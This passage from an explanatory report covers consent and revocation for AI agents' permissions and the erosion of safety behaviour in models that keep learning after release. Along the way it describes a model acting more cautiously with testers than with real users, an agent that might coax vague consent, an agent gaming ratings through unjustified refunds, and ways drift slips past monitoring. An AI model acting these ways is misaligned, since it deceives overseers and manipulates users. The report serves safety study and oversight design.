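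That is the main argument for approvals that users can give once and reuse. OpenAI's option to allow low-risk actions follows the same reasoning. OpenAI lists sending messages, deleting files, changing security settings and making purchases among the actions that may need further review. Zhang and colleagues also mention research on reusable consent rules that reduce repeated prompts, and on temporary access that ends with the task that justified it.

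The harm a forgotten permission can do depends on its scope. "Pay my household bills" leaves the agent to decide what counts as a bill. "Pay the electricity company up to €120 a month from the joint account until the end of March" specifies the payee, monthly limit, account and end date, and a gate can check all four with ordinary software rather than a language model.

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten permission lasts, but it brings back some of the prompts. Suppose Hanne has 15 lasting permissions and at some random moment stops wanting one of them, but forgets to cancel it. If permissions last 90 days, the unwanted one stays active for another 45 days on average, and she gets about 60 renewal requests a year. If they last 30 days, the average falls to 15 days, but she gets about 180 requests a year. The agent could use short periods for payments and long ones for reading her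 calendar, and put several renewals on one screen. It should also warn her before a payment permission runs out, or she may not find out until she is charged a late fee. When a permission expires, the system has to end the agent's login as well as change the setting.

Software could avoid more prompts by learning which requests a user approves and no longer asking about those. This works worst when the user changes her mind. Suppose Hanne has approved 24 electricity payments in a row, and the software's estimate that she will approve the next one is close to 100%. If it uses the exponential average with a learning rate of 0.1 and counts her cancellation as one refusal, the estimate falls only to about 90%, so the software still predicts that she would approve the next payment.

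The software can still use this kind of prediction to suggest a permission. After the 24th approval, it could ask Hanne whether she wants to allow these payments automatically for the next six months. If she agrees, her answer creates the permission. If she declines, the software shouldn't keep asking, because she would hardly be choosing freely if it asked every week until she gave in.

### Why withdrawing should be easier than granting

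A cancellation should take effect at once, and only an explicit act by the user should create a new permission. One reason for this asymmetry is that an unwanted action can do far more harm than an unnecessary prompt. Suppose a prompt takes €0.20 worth of Hanne's time, and a payment she didn't want costs her €100 in money and trouble. Paying without asking is then worthwhile only if the chance she would refuse is below 0.2%. Few predictions about people are that reliable, and she is far more likely to refuse after cancelling.

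The same calculation favours inferring permission for small, reversible actions. If an unwanted action costs only €1 to undo, the agent could skip the question whenever the chance of refusal was below 20%. A user might well want this for sorting her email or renaming files, but she can choose it herself by granting a lasting permission for low-risk actions. She then knows what she has allowed and can cancel it, whereas a permission the software has inferred may not appear in any list.

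If a company rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and certain user behaviour counts as permission, training can also teach the agent to encourage that behaviour. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings learned to talk people out of bookings that had failed. A model that needed a sign of consent might similarly learn to phrase its messages so that a vague "fine" counted as consent.

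An agent can still do what a request plainly involves, such as giving a restaurant the user's name to book a table. But that permission should end once the agent has made the booking.

When a user cancels a permission, the company should update the ledger first, so that the gate blocks new payments within moments. It can then stop scheduled tasks, sign out of websites, revoke access at the bank, tell any other agents that relied on the permission, and remove or mark the old instructions in memory. Some of these steps depend on other companies and may take longer, but the agent can't use the permission in the meantime if every action has to pass through the gate.

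A user can also withdraw permission halfway through a task. Suppose an agent has bought a flight but not yet booked the hotel when the user withdraws its permission to spend money. The agent should stop and tell her exactly what it has done. It shouldn't cancel the flight on its own initiative, because that is another action on her account and might cost her a fee.

Users won't always cancel permissions through a settings page. If Hanne types "stop paying things for me", the assistant should pause all payments and then ask whether she meant every bill or only some. If she meant only some, the pause delays the others by a few hours. The instruction has to come from her. If any text the assistant reads could cancel a permission, a stranger could stop her payments by sending her an email. A waiting period like Alice's, which delays loosening a limit, should not delay a cancellation.

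Strict rules can backfire if they make an agent tiresome to use. Someone who has to approve every calendar entry may switch to a mode that skips all approvals, which gives the agent far more freedom than a few sensible lasting permissions would have.

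## Testing and limiting a model that keeps changing

The gate that blocks Hanne's cancelled payments is ordinary software, and it will work the same next month as it does today. The assistant's other safe behaviors, such as refusing to help with a scam, depend on weights that the company changes every night. A test of those behaviors applies to one checkpoint, and by the next morning people are using a different one.

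### How a safety test goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers confirm that CodeBot refuses to write malware. After release, it keeps learning from its users, some of whom object when it refuses and say they are security professionals who need the code to test a client's defences. Most of these users are telling the truth, so CodeBot learns that people who push back are usually legitimate, and it gives in more often. After thousands of such exchanges, the original test results no longer describe how CodeBot behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

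User ratings would do little to correct this, because a criminal who pretends to be a security professional is also pleased to get the malware. If honest and dishonest users both rate the model highly for giving in, the ratings don't show which requests it should have refused.

Other test results can become outdated in the same way. CodeBot might learn techniques for breaking into computers from researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more cautiously with testers than with anyone else. Frequent testing could reinforce this habit if the test conversations end up in the training data, so the company has to keep them out.

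### How quickly safety behaviour wears away

CodeBot is a thought experiment, but researchers have measured similar losses in real models. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, with 5,000 ordinary examples of each, and then extended the series to finance and science. It scored the model's safety from 0 to 100 by averaging its refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias. The last column of the table shows the results with the paper's own protective method.

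| Latest subject | Ordinary fine-tuning | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 81.6 |

Changing the order of the first three subjects made little difference. After those three, the ordinary model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen only slightly, from 46.1 to 44.8, and it had become much better at the subjects. A company that tested only the model's abilities would have judged the training a success.

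These experiments used models from 2023 and trained them on each subject far more than one night's ratings might. The starting average of 91.4 also looks high, because it requires a truthfulness score of at least 74 even if the model refuses every harmful request and shows no bias. The direction of the change is better established than the exact figures.

Models can become less cautious without any human data. Shao, Ren and colleagues (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025) followed models that trained themselves by inventing coding tasks and solving them. Tests every ten steps showed that safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Another agent, which had trained itself to operate a computer, stopped avoiding phishing websites.

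Memory can have a similar effect while the weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise the strategies it had used on ordinary programming tasks. With these summaries in memory, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found the same pattern in agents built on seven different models. The agents saved notes from harmless web tasks and then received harmful ones. GPT-4o carried out 50% of the harmful tasks with its notes and 37% without them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out 23% and 17%. When the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, close to those without notes, so the content of the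 notes was responsible for the increase. The notes explained how to complete tasks but not when to decline them. Adding records of past refusals reduced the harm but made the agents refuse harmless requests too.

The decline can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent for 100 rounds and gave it ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings.

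### Comparing each version with a fixed baseline

A company can test every version of a model before releasing it. Jackson and colleagues do this for the checkpoints Cursor produces every five hours, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, recommends regression testing (checking that a new version can still do what the old one did) whenever learning changes a model's weights. The results depend largely on which old version the company uses for comparison.

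Suppose the assistant refuses 98% of a set of harmful requests, and the company accepts any update that lowers this rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points. A hundred updates could each pass and together lower the rate to 48%. At one update every five hours, this would take about three weeks.

Comparing the model with a fixed baseline prevents this. The monitor in SafeAnchor compares each version with the original model and raises an alarm when the refusal rate falls more than 5% below the original rate. In this example the limit is 0.95 × 98 = 93.1%, so the tenth update, which lowers the rate to 93%, sets off the alarm.

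A stricter limit on each step would not help much, because the changes are too small to measure reliably. With 1,000 test requests, a refusal rate near 98% has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a real fall of 0.5 points is hard to distinguish from chance. The company would need roughly 14,000 requests for each version to detect that fall reliably, but only a few hundred to detect a fall of five points.

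The company will sometimes have good reason to reset the baseline, for instance after deciding that the assistant had been refusing reasonable questions about medicines. A person should decide when to reset it, because each reset allows a further 5% loss. The company also needs a baseline for harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would pass the first test.

### A limit on the distance from the tested model

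A refusal rate measures only one behaviour. A broader limit compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to every possible answer, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a request x, it is:

D(x) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) · log( π₀(y | x) / π_t(y | x) )

Here π₀ is the policy of the tested model and π_t is the policy after t updates. The divergence is zero if the two policies agree, and it grows as the new model makes answers unlikely that the tested model favoured. A company can require the average over N test requests to stay below some limit κ:

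(1/N) Σ_x D(x) ≤ κ

For simplicity, suppose every answer is either a refusal or compliance. The divergence between a model that refuses 98% of the time and one that refuses 97.5% is about 0.0006. If the company compared each version only with the previous one and set a limit of 0.001, all 100 updates would pass. The divergences of the 100 steps would add up to only about 0.01, yet the divergence between the first model and the last would be 0.63. For small changes, divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so splitting a large change into many small steps makes the total much smaller. If the company instead compared each version with a fixed baseline and set κ = 0.02, it would stop the ninth update.

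SafeAnchor adds a KL penalty to training, but the penalty measures distance from the previous checkpoint, so it also needs the fixed refusal monitor. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan, 2026) provides some evidence for using a fixed reference. Ruellan trained two small models on coding, then German summaries, then science questions. One version of the training used distillation, which pulled the model's output probabilities towards those of the original model. This largely prevented the loss of safety. On average, attacks succeeded 5.4 percentage points less often than on the original model, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose by 5.1 points.

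An average can hide a large change that affects few people. If the divergence is 0.63 on 2% of requests and zero on the rest, the average is about 0.013, below the limit of 0.02. A model that learned to manipulate only 2% of its users could therefore pass, so the company should also set a limit for each kind of request and each kind of user.

The divergence also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. An assistant that learns to give shorter answers moves away from its baseline too. Guo and colleagues apply their penalty only to a set of safety-related examples, which leaves the model free to change elsewhere.

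### Protecting safety during training and repairing it afterwards

Most of SafeAnchor's benefit came from restricting the direction of each update. The method uses 500 examples of correct refusals and helpful answers to find the directions in the weights that most affect such answers. It then removes the part of each update that lies along those directions:

g′ = g − VVᵀg

Here g is the weight change computed from the new data, and the columns of V are the protected directions. If an update would move the weights three units along a protected direction and four along an unprotected one, only the four-unit move is kept. SafeAnchor relaxes this rule in the layers that matter less for safety, and recalculates the protected directions after each subject.

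With this restriction alone, the safety score after three subjects was 82.4 instead of 43.6. The KL penalty added 1.3 points, and the monitor and the retraining it triggers added 1.5. The model still learned the three subjects almost as well as without protection, scoring 61.4 compared with 62.7. Just making safety examples a tenth of the training data gave a safety score of 64.8.

Even with its protections, SafeAnchor's model lost about two points per subject, so a company that kept training would eventually have to repair it or start again from an older version. When the monitor raises an alarm, SafeAnchor retrains the model for 200 steps on a mix of safety examples and the current subject. This recovered 2.7 points, and doubling the number of steps added only 0.2. Shao and colleagues tried safety training on a model that had already trained itself, and its share of safe responses rose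 from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Both repairs gained about three points, which helps after a small loss but is far too little after a large one.

Heavier retraining can make a model refuse too many harmless requests. Ruellan also tested replay, which trains the model on stored refusals of harmful requests and stored answers to harmless ones. On Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was 51.1 percentage points lower than on the original model, but the refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 53.4 points. A company that retrains before every release therefore has to track both rates. It must also keep its test requests out of the retraining data, or the model may learn to pass the test without becoming safer.

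### Staged release, rollback, logs and separate parts

Experiments on small models support drift penalties and, to a lesser extent, brief safety retraining. Staged release and rollback are established engineering practices, while mandatory update logs and automatic circuit breakers are still mainly proposals.

In a staged release, the company gives a new version to a few users first. If a version fails badly in one conversation out of 10,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has a 63% chance of containing at least one failure, and somebody still has to notice it. Frequent updates leave less time to run the trial and notice failures. If a complaint takes two weeks to arrive and the company releases a version every five hours, the complaint is about a model 67 versions old.

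Rollback worked for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o because the fault was obvious and the company still had the previous version. A system that learns continually could roll back automatically. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues suggest circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer predict how the system will change. When an alarm is doubtful, pausing loses less than reversing because the model keeps what it has learned while someone investigates. Rolling back the weights doesn't remove the notes that the faulty version saved in users' memory files, so the company should review those too.

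An update log would record the starting checkpoint, data, reward and test results for each version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes requiring companies to keep detailed records of what a model learned after release. Shao and colleagues used their logs to trace the service agent's collapse back to a single refund. With weight updates, a log can narrow the search for a cause to one night's data, but it can't show what the model concluded from it. The log also has to comply with deletion requests, so it should identify Joel's conversations without keeping copies of them.

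The same initiative proposes separating the stable parts of a system, which would hold its safety behaviour, from the parts that learn. Researchers have described several similar designs. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) describes an assistant that collects facts and corrections during the day and uses them to train an adapter overnight, leaving the base model unchanged. *Position* (2026) favours keeping most experience in a separate memory and updating the core model only rarely.

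Keeping what a model learns separate from its original weights doesn't by itself keep its behaviour safe. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the learning took place in adapters, and the safety score still fell by more than half. Zhao and colleagues' agents are another example, since their weights never changed. A system's behaviour depends on all its parts together, so adding a new part can change how an old one behaves. Separation does make bad lessons easier to remove.

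### Looking inside the model and forecasting its path

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that companies will eventually be able to check a model's internal mechanisms as well as its answers. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, software could check those 50 after every update. This might take fewer resources than testing thousands of requests, and it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed. The initiative acknowledges that the tools don't exist yet.

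Early results suggest that testing a model that keeps changing will be difficult. *SafeEvo* (2026) found that different circuits, or groups of connected components, can produce refusals in the same model, and that these circuits shift gradually during safety training. A change in one circuit may therefore be harmless. Ruellan found the opposite problem, that a model may stop behaving safely even when the internal direction associated with refusal is preserved.

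Testing every version also becomes impossible when each user's copy learns separately. If an assistant has a million users and updates its memory of each one nightly, developers have a million new versions to test each day. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore propose testing how a system develops over time. Developers would run copies through long periods of simulated use, with ordinary users in some runs and hostile ones in others. At intervals, they would switch off learning and measure what each copy could do and tended to do. They could then use the records from these runs to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed system will change.

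Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two ways this plan could fail. Tiny initial differences might grow, as they do in weather, until long-range forecasts become useless. A system might also have several stable states, and the simulations might reach only the good ones, so even many good runs can't prove that no bad state exists. The service agent that changed after one refund suggests that this concern is realistic. Pacchiardi and colleagues respond that developers should find out how common these problems are in today's systems, then choose ways of learning that avoid them, such as limiting how much experience a system can accumulate before someone tests it again.

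### The case for bounded, readable updates

Developers could also choose kinds of learning that need less testing. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, part of a 2026 sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, recommends agents that store what they learn as text, which people can read, edit and roll back. The sequence also recommends bounded updates, which limit how far an agent can move from the version its developer tested. It cites coding agents that write notes to themselves in ordinary files as an example to follow. If such agents become common, other software will depend on their notes, and developers will be slower to replace the notes with something people can't read.

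The sequence describes several ways a model's goals and values, as well as its refusals, could change after release. A developer can choose training tasks carefully before release, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever job it does. That job may reward the wrong things, much as billing by the hour can make people less honest about their time.

An agent might also change its goals by reflecting on them. Suppose it has learned both to follow instructions and to prevent suffering, and the two conflict. It might resolve this by adopting a simpler and broader principle that treats both as special cases, a process called value systematization. The result could be an improvement or a disaster, and it would be hard to predict. A chatbot without memory loses the new principle when the conversation ends, but an agent that learns continually can save it, and agents that share a memory can pass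 it on.

Nobody has yet shown this happening in a deployed system. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* proposes experiments to look for it, such as giving a model conflicting goals that normally apply in different situations, then placing it in a situation where they all apply. It also takes seriously the possibility that agents will reflect only on their methods, or that good training will leave them content with their existing goals.

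Experts also disagree about whether agents that learn continually will drift from their goals. *Perspectives on continual learning* reports a small survey of AI safety researchers conducted for the same sequence. Eight of nine respondents expected such agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected the first economically transformative ones to undergo significant goal drift as a result. One respondent thought that an agent with a single coherent goal would have little reason to reconsider it. The organisers describe the survey as fairly low-effort, so it is better evidence that researchers disagree than that goal drift is likely or unlikely.

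Another objection is that text may not be enough for continual learning. The researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that open-ended learning is impossible without changes to the weights. If he is right, companies that want the most capable agents will have to give up some readability. But in February 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that written skills and context would largely solve continual learning. One survey respondent doubted that safety researchers could influence the choice between text and weight changes, because one approach will either work better or not, and many other people are already looking for the better one.

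The experiments on memory suggest that reading an agent's saved notes may not be enough to find a problem with them. A reviewer would probably have approved each note that Zhao and colleagues' agents saved, because each described how to complete a harmless task. The danger came from the notes' combined effect on the agent, which the researchers found by testing the agent with the notes in place. Storing lessons as text still makes such a problem easy to undo.

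### Rules for systems that learn after release

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current rules assume a clear line between developing a system and deploying it. That is only partly true of the European Union's AI Act, which has provisions for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety functions in some regulated products.

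Article 15 of the Act deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. For example, a hiring tool that learns from the careers of the people it recommended gets no data on how the people it rejected would have done, so its early mistakes can reinforce themselves.

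Under Article 43, a provider must normally repeat its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. If the system continues to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so what the exemption covers depends largely on how precisely the provider describes the changes.

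Under the Act's original schedule, these duties would begin on August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check which dates now apply to them. A general assistant doesn't become high-risk merely because it learns. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2, 2025, and those with the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks.

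A December 2022 law lets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise predetermined change control plans for medical devices. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and can later make the changes described in the plan without applying again. Under the FDA's guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The plan can cover automatic updates, but the device must keep its intended use.

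Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided each version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a test set never used for training. If a company later seeks clearance for another device by comparing it with this one, the law requires the comparison to use the version that the FDA authorised before any planned changes. This prevents a series of small changes from becoming the new standard.

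Both systems leave the details to the plan, and a poor plan could permit the collapse in the earlier example. If it allowed each update to perform 0.5 points worse than the last, performance could fall by 50 points over 100 updates. A good plan is also easier to write for a stroke detector, which has one measurable task, than for an assistant whose users may ask it anything.
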